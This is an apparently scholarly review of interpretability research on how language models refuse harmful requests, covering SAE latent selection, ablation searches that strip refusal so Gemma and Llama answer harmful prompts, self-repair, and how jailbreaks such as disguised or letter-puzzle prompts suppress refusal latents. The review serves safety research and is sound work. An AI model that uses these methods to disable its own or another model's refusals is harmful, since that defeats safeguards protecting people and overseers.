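Selecting latents by activation difference did by far the most damage on Gemma, cutting the GSM8K score by 39.0 points, against 2.1 for the combined method. On Alpaca, the loss rose to 1.012, which means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from 75% to about 36%. The intervention multiplies activations, so it has no effect on a latent whose activation is zero. At least some of these latents must therefore have been active on mathematics problems, so they are not specific to refusal, even if they contribute to it. Activation difference may have picked them because they activate strongly on all kinds of text, so that even a small relative difference between harmful and harmless prompts gives a high score.

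The combined method has less of an advantage over attribution patching in limiting side effects than Yeo and colleagues suggest. They write that it consistently has the smallest drop in accuracy, except for Llama on ARC. In their results, this is true only for Gemma on GSM8K, where it beats attribution patching by 0.1 points. Attribution patching does better in the other three comparisons, and the combined method has the largest drop of all for Llama on ARC. The combined method has the lowest loss on Gemma, but on Llama, every set of latents raised the loss more than projecting out the refusal direction did. The combined method's advantage is therefore mainly in how well it weakens refusal.

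Yeo and colleagues also tested Gemma with increasingly strong negative scaling. The share of harmful answers rose from 29% to 55%, 68% and 75%, then fell to 70%. ARC accuracy stayed at 73% for the first three steps, then fell to 71% and 69%. The rise in harmful answers is consistent with the latents controlling refusal. The final drop probably occurred because the scaling damaged the text, since the HarmBench classifier does not count a broken reply as harmful.

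Yeo and colleagues found the latents and the refusal direction on the same prompts they used for the evaluation. They did this deliberately, because they wanted to know which method best finds the causes of refusal on given prompts, not which latents would work on new ones. Attribution patching and the combined method also chose a separate list of latents for each prompt. The results therefore suggest that a short list of latents can control the refusal of a given prompt, but they don't show whether one list would work for all prompts. There is some evidence that it might, since over 60% of the refusal latents they found on one dataset were also among those they had found on another.

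The second limitation concerns tuning, since the paper reports one scaling constant per model rather than one for each selection method. A constant that suits one list of latents may be too strong for another, particularly one containing latents with large activations, so tuning each method separately might have reduced the damage from latents selected by activation difference.

The test used negative scaling instead of ablation, so the model may not need the best-scoring latents to refuse.

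### Latents that detect an input and latents that change the output

The failure of activity-based selection makes more sense if detecting something and acting on it are separate jobs in the model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov measure the two separately. They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into predictions. This technique, the logit lens, gives a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the latent would promote most if it acted directly on the output.

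The input score asks whether the latent fires on those same tokens. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which it fires most strongly in a sample of texts, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score is a small steering experiment. They run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They then look at the token from $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest and compute

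$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that amplifying the latent makes the model almost certain to produce the token.

Two latents in Gemma 2 show the difference between firing on a word and promoting one. The first fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it more made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to the right degree produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Someone who chose latents for steering by the words they fire on would pick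 the first type and miss the second.

Arad and her co-authors scored 100 randomly chosen latents at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, and few latents had both. They steered with the latents and counted how often words from $\ell$ appeared in the text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Discarding latents at random gave no such improvement. However, part of this gain is built into the measure because the output score and the word count use the same list of tokens.

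Their test on AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods, avoids the overlap by having a language model rate the text for the intended concept, fluency and adherence to the instructions. Filtering latents by output score raised the combined rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The claimed improvement of two to three times is relative to the lower SAE scores that AxBench originally reported, 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering still clearly helps when compared with their own unfiltered rerun, but the improvement is smaller, about 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31.

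None of these experiments tested refusal, and the output score might work less well for it. Middle layers had low input and output scores, and the most effective refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B comes from just past the middle of the model. A latent there may cause refusal by activating later latents, without directly promoting any particular word. It would then have a low output score even if it had a large effect on whole replies. The score also relies on extreme amplification, so a high score is evidence of control but doesn't show what the latent does at its natural values.

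Two other studies give evidence against ranking latents by activity. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) replaced half of the 100 top-ranked latents with random lower-ranked ones and found that some of the resulting sets steered the model better. They did not test refusal. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied refusal using transcoders, which are sparse networks related to SAEs, and found that ranking units by influence on the output worked better than ranking them by activation.

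### Do written labels predict what a latent does?

A latent's label usually describes the texts on which it fires, so the label predicts the latent's effects no better than those texts do. The most detailed test of this is a study of social bias by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic. They picked 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose labels related to bias or political ideology, steered the model with each one, and measured the change in its answers to multiple-choice questions. They also tested the model's general knowledge, which held up reasonably well within a moderate range of steering strengths that was the same for all 29 latents. The effects below come from within that range.

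Some labels predicted the effect of steering well. Steering with a latent labelled as a pro-life and anti-abortion stance, from the negative to the positive end of the range, increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But the same latent also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent whose label was about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. The pro-life latent did not appear to fire on texts about immigration at all, so someone looking for the latents that control the model's answers on immigration would have had no reason to include it.

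A label can also describe a latent's topic correctly without indicating the direction of its effect. Turning up a latent that fired on discussions of gender bias, labelled "gender bias awareness", increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, though the label might suggest a decrease. It also increased the age bias score by 13%. Similarly, a latent that fires on discussions of dangerous requests could make refusal more likely, make it less likely or have no effect on it, and could also affect other behaviour.

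Durmus and colleagues studied 29 latents out of millions, and their accuracy estimates are noisy because they sampled ten answers per question. They also found in limited experiments that changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering. So the effects that the labels would not have predicted may come partly from associations between political topics in the model, and not only from poor labels.

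Prakash and colleagues tested labels for harm directly, but against the latents' activations rather than their effects. They used five categories, such as privacy violations and false information, and assigned a Llama latent to a category if it was active on any harmful prompt in that category. Three annotators then read each latent's label and the texts on which it fired most strongly, and chose the categories that seemed to apply, or none. The sample had 70 latents, 40 from the ablation search and 30 chosen at random. The majority judgement agreed with the activation-based categories only 13.42% of the time.

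This figure shows that a latent's activity on harmful prompts is a poor guide to whether people would recognise it as concerning that kind of harm. It doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because any non-zero activation, however weak or rare, was enough to place a latent in a category. A latent for commas would probably fire on prompts in all five categories, while a sensible annotator would choose none, so the activation-based categories would disagree with the annotator's choice even if the label was accurate. The figure also doesn't measure whether the latent affects refusal.

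The labels of the latents that the ablation search kept are also hard to interpret. Prakash and colleagues grouped the 110 Llama latents from the search's first stages by label. Of these, 7 concerned harm, violence or safety, 22 concerned punctuation, and 59 fitted no group. The labels may miss what these latents do in a chat model, because they were based on a general collection of texts rather than on refusals. Alternatively, the search may have kept latents that are unrelated to safety but whose removal disrupts how the model starts its reply.

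Yeo and colleagues look at a latent's label only after an intervention has shown that the latent affects refusal. Several of these latents had labels about caution or the need for approval, which fits a role in refusal. The labels of others had no clear connection to refusal, so a search that began with labels would have missed them.

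## Does a model stop refusing when its refusal latents are removed?

Zeroing a large set of refusal latents often stops a model from refusing. Prakash and colleagues found this in an ablation search, though it happened far more often in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing can show that a set of latents is necessary for refusal, unlike the negative scaling that Yeo and colleagues used on the same two models. Oddly, many latents in the successful sets were inactive on the prompts, yet the ablation often failed when they were left out.

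### Searching for a set whose removal stops refusal

Prakash and colleagues searched separately for each of 861 harmful prompts. They began with a pool of latents whose decoder directions lie close to the refusal direction, then pruned it by testing small random groups. For each group, they compared the probability that the reply begins with "I" when the group was among the zeroed latents ($P_{\text{with}}$) and when it was not ($P_{\text{without}}$):

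$$\Delta = \frac{|P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}|}{P_{\text{with}}}$$

They kept groups with a large enough $\Delta$. This can keep a useless latent if it is in the same group as a useful one, so they repeated the pruning with different random groups and kept only the latents that remained every time.

This score is a loose test of whether a latent supports refusal. It measures relative change, so a group that moves the probability between 0.001 and 0.002 scores as highly as one that moves it between 0.4 and 0.8. It also ignores the direction of the change, so a group can be kept because zeroing it makes "I" more likely. What the model wrote after the ablation is stronger evidence. The table gives those results, with approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

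| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 861 | 861 |
| Harmful answers without ablation | 4 | 71 |
| Harmful compliance rate after zeroing the pruned sets | 33% (about 284) | 70% (about 603) |
| Distinct latents in the pruned sets | 2,538 | 110 |
| Latents inactive on the prompts concerned | 1,656 | 77 |
| Harmful answers with the inactive latents left out of the ablation | 103 | 372 |

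Llama gave harmful answers to roughly 600 prompts after the chosen sets of latents were removed. It would have answered a few dozen of these anyway, but its refusals of the rest depended on at least some of the removed latents. Removing random latents instead had almost no effect. The result doesn't show that every latent in a set was necessary. It also doesn't show that a set would work on a new prompt, because the search scored each set on the prompt that produced it.

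The gap between 2,538 latents and Llama's 110 mostly reflects the size of the starting pools, not how compact refusal is in Llama. Llama's pool was kept small because zeroing many latents at once broke its replies. By the paper's description, that pool also held about 110 latents, which would mean that almost every candidate survived pruning for at least one prompt. Both totals count latents across all prompts, so neither is the number that had to be ablated to stop a single refusal.

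### Inactive latents that changed the outcome

Prakash and colleagues then checked whether the surviving latents had fired on the prompts the search had chosen them for. About two thirds had not, which is not very surprising because the starting pool was based on decoder directions and ignored activations. More surprisingly, when they left the inactive latents out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell by more than a third on Llama and by almost two thirds on Gemma.

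Since zeroing an inactive latent changes nothing, some of these must have become active after the ablation removed the others. Here is an invented example with two latents, where B becomes active only when A is gone:

| Latents set to zero | Activation of A | Activation of B | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | Refusal |
| B | 3 | 0 | Refusal |
| A | 0 | 2 | Refusal |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Harmful answer |

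An experimenter who zeroed one latent at a time would see three refusals and conclude that neither latent mattered. Only the last row shows that the model needs at least one of them to refuse. Prakash and colleagues interpret latents like B as redundant parts of the refusal mechanism, which stay inactive until an ablation suppresses the latents that normally produce refusal.

### Self-repair in language models

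This interpretation builds on earlier work on larger parts of models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer than it had before. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, but the general term is self-repair.

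McGrath and colleagues separate a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the answer, from the total effect of removing it:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{compensation by later layers}$$

*The Hydra Effect* found that when a middle layer was removed, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. So if a layer adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, removing it might lower the score by only 0.3. The paper warns that a weak ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant. It leaves open whether later layers also compensate when individual features are removed, rather than whole layers.

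Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when a single attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) is ablated, the rest of the model usually compensates for part of the loss. The amount of this self-repair varied widely between prompts. For some heads, the direct effect on the output hardly predicted how much the output changed after ablation. If latents behave similarly, an experimenter can't correct for self-repair by multiplying the result of each single-latent ablation by the same factor.

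Philosophers distinguish two kinds of causal redundancy. In overdetermination, several causes are active together and each would be enough alone. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from doing so. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classes the hydra effect as preemption and argues that intervening on one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring individual components in an intact model can also fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method removes the main components first, then looks for others whose ablation effect has grown. When applied to attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a small, well-studied model, the method recovered the known backups.

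### Looking for latents that work together

After dropping the inactive latents, Prakash and colleagues searched for others that might interact with those that remained. They used a factorization machine, a classifier that gives a weight to each pair of inputs as well as to each single input:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\,x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $w_i$ is its own weight, and $v_i$ is a short vector that the classifier learns for it. The weight of a pair of latents is the dot product of their vectors. Suppose one latent responds to weapons and another to requests for instructions. Each has a weight of 0.1, and the pair has a weight of 0.8. At an activation of 1, either latent alone adds 0.1 to the score, but the two together add 1.0. A linear probe has no pair term, so it would add only 0.2.

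They trained the classifier to tell 521 harmful prompts from 521 harmless ones, and it classified 98% of held-out prompts correctly. They then picked latents whose vectors resembled those of the latents from the pruned sets, and included them in the ablation. The harmful compliance rate was 57% on Llama, with 556 distinct latents, and 31% on Gemma, with 2,702. Both rates are lower than those for the full pruned sets, a difference they attribute to dropping the redundant latents.

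When they instead ranked Llama's latents by their weights in a linear probe and zeroed the top ones, Llama gave harmful answers to only 101 prompts. They conclude that refusal latents interact in a fundamentally non-linear way. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the factorization machine's ranking started from latents that ablation had already linked to refusal, and the probe's ranking did not. Both classifiers also learned to recognise harmful prompts, so a large pair weight means that two activations together help to identify such prompts, not that they jointly cause refusal. The ablations of inactive latents are better evidence of non-linearity, because adding up separate effects can't account for a latent that matters only when others are removed.

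The two models differed most when the experimenters zeroed only the newly found latents. Llama gave harmful answers to 330 of 372 prompts (89%), but Gemma to just 8 (3%). They also measured how each group of latents affected the other:

| Latents zeroed | Effect on | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New latents | Active latents from the pruned sets | 3% switched off, no fall in the rest | 12% switched off on average, 81% fall in the rest |
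| Latents from the pruned sets | New latents | All switched off | 10% switched off, 32% mean fall in activation |

In Gemma, the new latents seem to be downstream effects of the pruned sets and to have little influence of their own. In Llama, each group affects the other. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, but both groups span many layers, so early latents in each group can influence later latents in the other. Prakash and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mechanism is more diffuse, which would also fit its lower compliance rate. But part of the difference may come from the SAEs or from the search, which they stopped early on Gemma to save compute.

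Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The 372 Llama prompts are presumably those that still got harmful answers without the inactive latents. The matching number for Gemma is 103, but 8 out of 103 would be 8%, not 3%. The 3% fits the roughly 267 prompts on which the later Gemma ablation succeeded, so the two percentages probably have different denominators. For Llama, subtracting 372 from 861 leaves 489, which is 57% of 861, the same as the compliance rate with the new latents included. The 57% may be a separate result, or someone may have counted failures as successes. The extended version of the paper repeats the figures without resolving this. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between the models is large either way.

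### Activating the dormant latents on harmless prompts

If dormant latents are a backup for refusal, activating them should make a model refuse. Prakash and colleagues tested this on five harmless requests, including one for a story and one for a pasta recipe. They clamped the latents to positive values on the beginning-of-sequence token, because many had become active there after the ablation.

At a low value, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At a higher one, it called meditation illegal and declined to answer. It also refused to explain how to make pasta, and when asked for 20 prime numbers, it wrote one and then said it was unable to help. At the highest value, its sentences were mostly incoherent but still contained phrases such as "I will not".

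Llama never clearly refused. As the value rose, it began to repeat words, sometimes including "no". The paper suggests this may indicate a tendency to refuse, but Llama also repeated "Making" and "Theory", so the repetition looks more like a general breakdown in its output.

The Gemma replies are good evidence that these latents can push the model towards refusal. A comparison activating random latents on the same token would strengthen that evidence, because some models may refuse when their activations are disturbed in other ways. Even then, a latent that produces refusals when clamped might never act as a backup when the model's usual refusal latents are removed.

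### Did the dormant latents take over, or did the ablation disturb the model?

Prakash and colleagues write that the only plausible explanation is that silent latents switch on and compensate. The claim that some latents switched on is well supported, since the ablation results require it and the researchers also recorded the new activations. It is less certain that these latents compensated by taking over a function of the missing ones, because an ablation can activate latents in several other ways.

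One form of self-repair is a by-product of normalisation. Models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it. For example, the vector $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ at length one. If an ablation removes 2 from the first coordinate, the vector is $(1, 4)$, which becomes about $(0.24, 0.97)$. The second coordinate is now about a fifth larger after rescaling, although no part of the model has compensated for the ablation. A latent in a later layer that was just below its firing threshold could become active from rescaling alone. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and that zero ablation, the method used in the refusal search, changes the length most. They suspect that many reported cases of self-repair may just result from putting the model in a state it never normally reaches.

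Another possibility is that the apparent backup was already at work. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal in one or two important neurons gradually instead of deleting it. Their task was to judge statements true or false, and their four models included a larger Gemma 2 and a Llama 3. Within the natural range, a later component's contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

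$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The variable $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier signal, from 1 in the unmodified model to −1 when the signal is fully reversed. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the signal in the unmodified model. With $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$, for example, its contribution is −2 in the unmodified model and 1 when $\lambda$ is zero. The same rule produces both values, although the change looks like a backup switching on. Of the 81 components tested, 52 were counterweights.

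A latent at exactly zero may be held there by an opposing signal. Many SAE latents can't go negative, so they read zero whether the signal along their direction is absent or opposing, and such a latent might become active if the opposition eased. It is unknown whether this happens in refusal, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer.

Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The reversal grows with the strength of that output. Zeroing latents in one layer should therefore change what the next layer cancels, and so change the activations of later latents, even if the model has no backup mechanism for refusal.

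An ablation can also activate a pathway the model never normally uses. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and those from class B activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs changes the network's answer to A, as expected, but through a third unit that no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the answer would think the experiment had found the normal mechanism.

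The refusal search could have this problem. Zero is an ordinary value for each latent, but setting a whole set of refusal latents to zero while the rest of the activation still reflects a harmful request may create a combination that no prompt produces. The network in Grant and colleagues proves only that such hidden routes can exist, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks have no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

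The strongest reason to doubt the backup interpretation for Llama is where its dormant latents became active. After the ablation, 74% of them fired on the special tokens around the request, and about 97% of those fired on the start token. No token can draw on later ones, so the state at the start token is the same for every request, unless the ablation itself differs between requests. A latent that fires there can't be a second detector for harmful requests, though it could still influence refusal because later tokens draw on the start token.

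Llama's start token is also a poor place to interpret latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's activations at a middle layer, but only 3% once they exclude the first token. In SAEs they trained themselves, 62 latents jointly reconstructed this direction. These latents fired almost only on the start token, and just 3% of them reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. The latents' contributions partly cancel out, so removing one can harm the model by leaving the contributions it offset in place.

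About 31% of the labels for Llama's dormant latents concern punctuation or programming syntax. This suggests that the latents are unrelated to refusal, but the evidence is inconclusive because a label based on ordinary text may be a poor guide to what a latent does on the start token.

The start token matters less for Gemma, whose dormant latents fired on a range of tokens and had only 16% of their activity on the start token. That 16% is hard to interpret because Gemma's SAEs never learned to reconstruct start-token activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper that introduced these SAEs, reports that their training data left out start tokens. Even so, some of the dormant latents had labels about harm or uncertainty, and clamping them produced recognisable refusals. The case for a genuine backup is therefore stronger in Gemma, even though the ablation search worked less well there.

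Removing the latents can also damage the model's general ability. Prakash and colleagues describe the damage as slight, which is fair for Gemma, whose cross-entropy on the Pile rose from 3.40 to 3.55. Llama's rose from 2.46 to 3.35, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next word or word-piece fell from about 8.5% to 3.5%. Projecting out the refusal direction instead left Llama's cross-entropy at 2.46.

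This damage doesn't account for the harmful answers, because the HarmBench classifier shouldn't count broken text as a success. But it makes the result for the dormant latents harder to interpret. When the experimenters left those latents active, fewer replies were harmful, either because the model refused again or because its text broke down. The paper gives an example of refusal returning but doesn't report how often this happened.

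It would help to decide between these explanations if the ablation were repeated without changing the start token, and refusals were scored separately from broken text. The repeat could also set each latent to its value on a similar harmless prompt instead of zero, which would keep the model closer to a normal state. If dormant latents still became active on the request itself, and the model still refused until they were removed, the case for self-repair would be much stronger.

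## Do harm latents trigger refusal latents, and do jailbreaks silence them?

Weakening harm latents also weakens refusal latents, so harm latents have at least some influence on refusal latents. Refusal latents are much less active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses a plainly worded version of the request. It is less certain that this drop causes the model to comply. The most direct test would be to restore the refusal latents' activity on the jailbroken prompt and check whether the model refuses again, but published experiments have only approximated this.

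### The proposed chain

In the proposed chain, harmful content in a prompt activates harm latents, which activate refusal latents in later layers, and the refusal latents make the model start its reply with a refusal. This would explain why a model can refuse requests about poison, fraud and hacking in much the same words. Each subject would have its own harm latents, but all of them could activate one shared set of refusal latents.

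Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a chain of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Instead of SAEs, which reconstruct activations, they used transcoders, which imitate the computation inside a layer. For a single prompt, they graphed how the active transcoder units influenced one another. When a user asked plainly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activated units for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated units for making a bomb, then units for requests about dangerous weapons, and then units for harmful requests in general. The last group raised the probability of the reply beginning with "I", as Haiku's refusals usually do.

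Lindsey and colleagues also estimated connections that hold across prompts. Units for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, fed into units that respond to many kinds of harmful request. The danger units mostly activate on ordinary text, while the harmful-request units typically activate in conversations with a chat assistant. They suggest that a model learns about separate dangers from general text, and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

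In support of this, they found very few refusal units in dictionaries trained only on general text. Yeo and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had trained on Gemma and Llama before chat fine-tuning, so their SAEs may lack some of the latents that matter most for refusal.

### Reversing the harm latents

To separate harm latents from refusal latents without relying on labels, Yeo and colleagues took seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, that the models refused more than 80% of the time. They listed the most influential latents for each category. They called the latents that appeared on all seven lists refusal latents (7 on Gemma 2 2B and 10 on Llama 3.1 8B) and the rest harm latents.

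The two groups therefore differ in how many categories share them, but not necessarily in meaning. A latent that detected every kind of harm would be on all seven lists and count as a refusal latent. One of Llama's refusal latents has a label about violence and the consequences of conflict. Conversely, some latents with labels about legal terminology or consequences count as harm latents because they were on several lists but not all seven. These may belong to a later step, since Yeo and colleagues suggest that there may be intermediate steps between harm and refusal, such as legality and consequences.

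They then multiplied the harm latents by a negative constant and measured the refusal latents on the closing tokens of the prompt:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A(R) - A(R \mid \text{do}(H))}{A(R)}$$

Here $A(R)$ is the refusal latents' activation in the unmodified model, and $A(R \mid \text{do}(H))$ is their activation after the change to the harm latents. If the activation falls from 10 to 5, the suppression is 0.5. The table shows averages over the seven categories.

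| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal latents, harm latents reversed | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Suppression of refusal latents, random latents reversed | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Fall in the probability of "I", harm latents reversed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in the probability of "I", random latents reversed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Reversing the harm latents cut the refusal latents' activation by about half, much more than reversing random latents did. Each random set was 100 times as large as the harm set, which helps make the comparison fair because most latents are inactive on any given prompt.

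But the harm latents probably contribute less than half of the refusal latents' normal activation. Multiplying a latent by −1 changes the residual stream twice as much as zeroing it, and this experiment used a larger negative multiplier. If the effect were linear, zeroing the harm latents would have lowered the refusal latents by a quarter at most. The comparison with random latents also favored the harm latents, because Yeo and colleagues had selected them partly for their closeness to the refusal direction, so reversing them pushes the residual stream directly away from refusal. Random latents equally close to that direction would have made a better comparison.

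Another of their experiments comes closer to testing mediation. They reversed each category's harm latents while freezing the refusal latents at their original values. On Llama, this largely failed to stop refusals. When the refusal latents could change too, reversing the harm latents lowered the probability of "I" as the opening word by 0.37. These results suggest that most of the harm latents' effect on Llama passes through the refusal latents. The comparison is loose, because the first experiment counted harmful answers and the second measured only the opening word. On Gemma, the harm latents kept more of their effect when the refusal latents were frozen, so they may also influence refusal by another route.

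### Adding a harm latent to a harmless request

If harm latents trigger refusal, adding one to a harmless prompt should make the model refuse it. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. They wrote three harmless requests that the model seemed close to refusing: how to hug a person, how to test a new bacterium in a laboratory, and how to get a client to pay. The unmodified model answered all three.

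To choose latents from an early layer, they computed for each latent $j$

$$g_j = d_j \cdot \nabla_h\,(\hat{r} \cdot h_{\text{later}})$$

where $h$ is the early activation and $h_{\text{later}}$ is the activation at the end of the prompt in a middle layer. The score estimates how much adding one unit of the latent would increase the refusal direction later on. Unlike attribution, it does not include the latent's own activation, so an inactive latent can score highly.

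They added the top latents to the prompt but not the reply, usually at about their highest recorded activation. With a latent for sexual content, the model refused the hugging request, saying it would involve sexually explicit material. With one for infectious disease, it refused the laboratory request and mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. With one for scams, it refused to explain how to scam people, although the user had only asked about getting paid. The lowest-scoring latents for the hugging request concerned things like social gestures, farewells and greetings. Random latents had a smaller effect on the refusal direction.

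These replies suggest that the added latents changed what the model took the request to be about. However, a commenter on the post wrote that models may decide to refuse before they write a justification, which would make the stated reasons only circumstantial evidence of what caused the refusal.

Lee and colleagues describe the study as preliminary because it covers only three prompts, which they wrote themselves, and one layer, which they picked arbitrarily. The study is evidence that a harm latent can be sufficient for refusal when its activation is high, but it doesn't show that the same latents produce refusals of harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues suspect that their method would work less well on harmful prompts, because the refusal direction may already be close to its maximum.

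### Separating a judgement of harm from a refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether harm and refusal are different signals. They used one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal, instead of SAE latents, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

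The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction could both make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the highest refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues described a user's request to the model, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judges the request harmful should answer "Certainly", while one that only tends to refuse should answer "No".

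On harmless requests, Qwen2 normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The other models behaved similarly.

This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, and it fits a chain in which a judgement of harm comes first. But the link from harm to refusal varied in strength between models. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, and Zhao and colleagues speculate that a signal of harm is not always enough to cause refusal. They also found that harmfulness directions differ more between risk categories than refusal directions do, as one would expect if many harm signals fed a shared refusal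 signal.

### A refusal that the chain does not explain

Some refusals don't seem to follow this chain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a prompt that asked Haiku how to make a bomb but spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters. Haiku refused, and the graph looked much like the one for the plain request, except that the researchers found no units specific to making a bomb.

They then changed the request to ask how to detect a bomb, which is harmless. Haiku still refused and replied as though the user had asked about creating explosives. When the researchers traced what activated the harmful-request units, they mostly reached the transcoder's reconstruction error. They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but they had no direct evidence. If they are right, the form of a prompt can trigger refusal as well as its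 content.

### What happens to the latents in a jailbreak

Yeo and colleagues studied jailbreaks using prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, which disguises harmful requests in harmless-looking language. About 70% of these prompts succeeded on each model. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each prompt so that the harm was explicit. Gemma refused only 38% of the rewritten prompts and Llama 42%, and the analysis covers only the prompts each model refused. The table shows how much lower the latents' activations were on the disguised prompt than on the explicit version.

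| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal latents, successful jailbreaks | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Refusal latents, failed jailbreaks | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Harm latents, successful jailbreaks | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Harm latents, failed jailbreaks | 0.30 | 0.05 |

On both models, the activation of refusal latents fell about four times as much in successful jailbreaks as in failed ones. On Llama, the activation of harm latents barely changed, so successful jailbreaks seem to stop harm latents from triggering refusal latents. On Gemma, the activation of harm latents fell too. Yeo and colleagues suggest this is because SAE latents often respond to particular words, which the disguised prompts avoid. But they also found that most of Gemma's large differences came from the closing tokens, where refusal latents are most active. Some of Gemma's "harm" latents may therefore be directly involved in refusal.

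Zhao and colleagues found that the effect depends on the type of jailbreak. They scored each prompt by how close its activations were to those of typical harmful or refused prompts. Optimised suffixes and prompt templates generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording could lower the harmfulness score too. *JailbreakLens* (2024) also reports that jailbreaks weaken model components that promote refusal and strengthen those that promote agreement, across several attack methods and models.

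Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which the harm signal hardly formed. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a letter puzzle, and Haiku wrote the word piece by piece without combining the letters into an internal representation of the word. Once it had written the word, the two most plausible refusal-related units reached only about 30% and 10% of their activation on the plain request. Haiku began to comply and refused only at the start of its next sentence, after its own reply had made the request explicit. This jailbreak seems to have worked by delaying the signal that activates the refusal units rather than directly suppressing them.

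### Why the fall in refusal latents is only a correlation

Yeo and colleagues sorted the prompts by whether the model complied, then compared the latents between the two groups. A latent that only reflected the outcome would also differ between the groups, even if the jailbreak acted entirely through the reconstruction error.

Reversing latents found by the same method makes the models answer harmful requests, but a successful jailbreak changes those latents much less. On Llama, it leaves the refusal latents at about 60% of their value on the plain prompt, and it isn't clear that this reduction would be enough to make the model comply.

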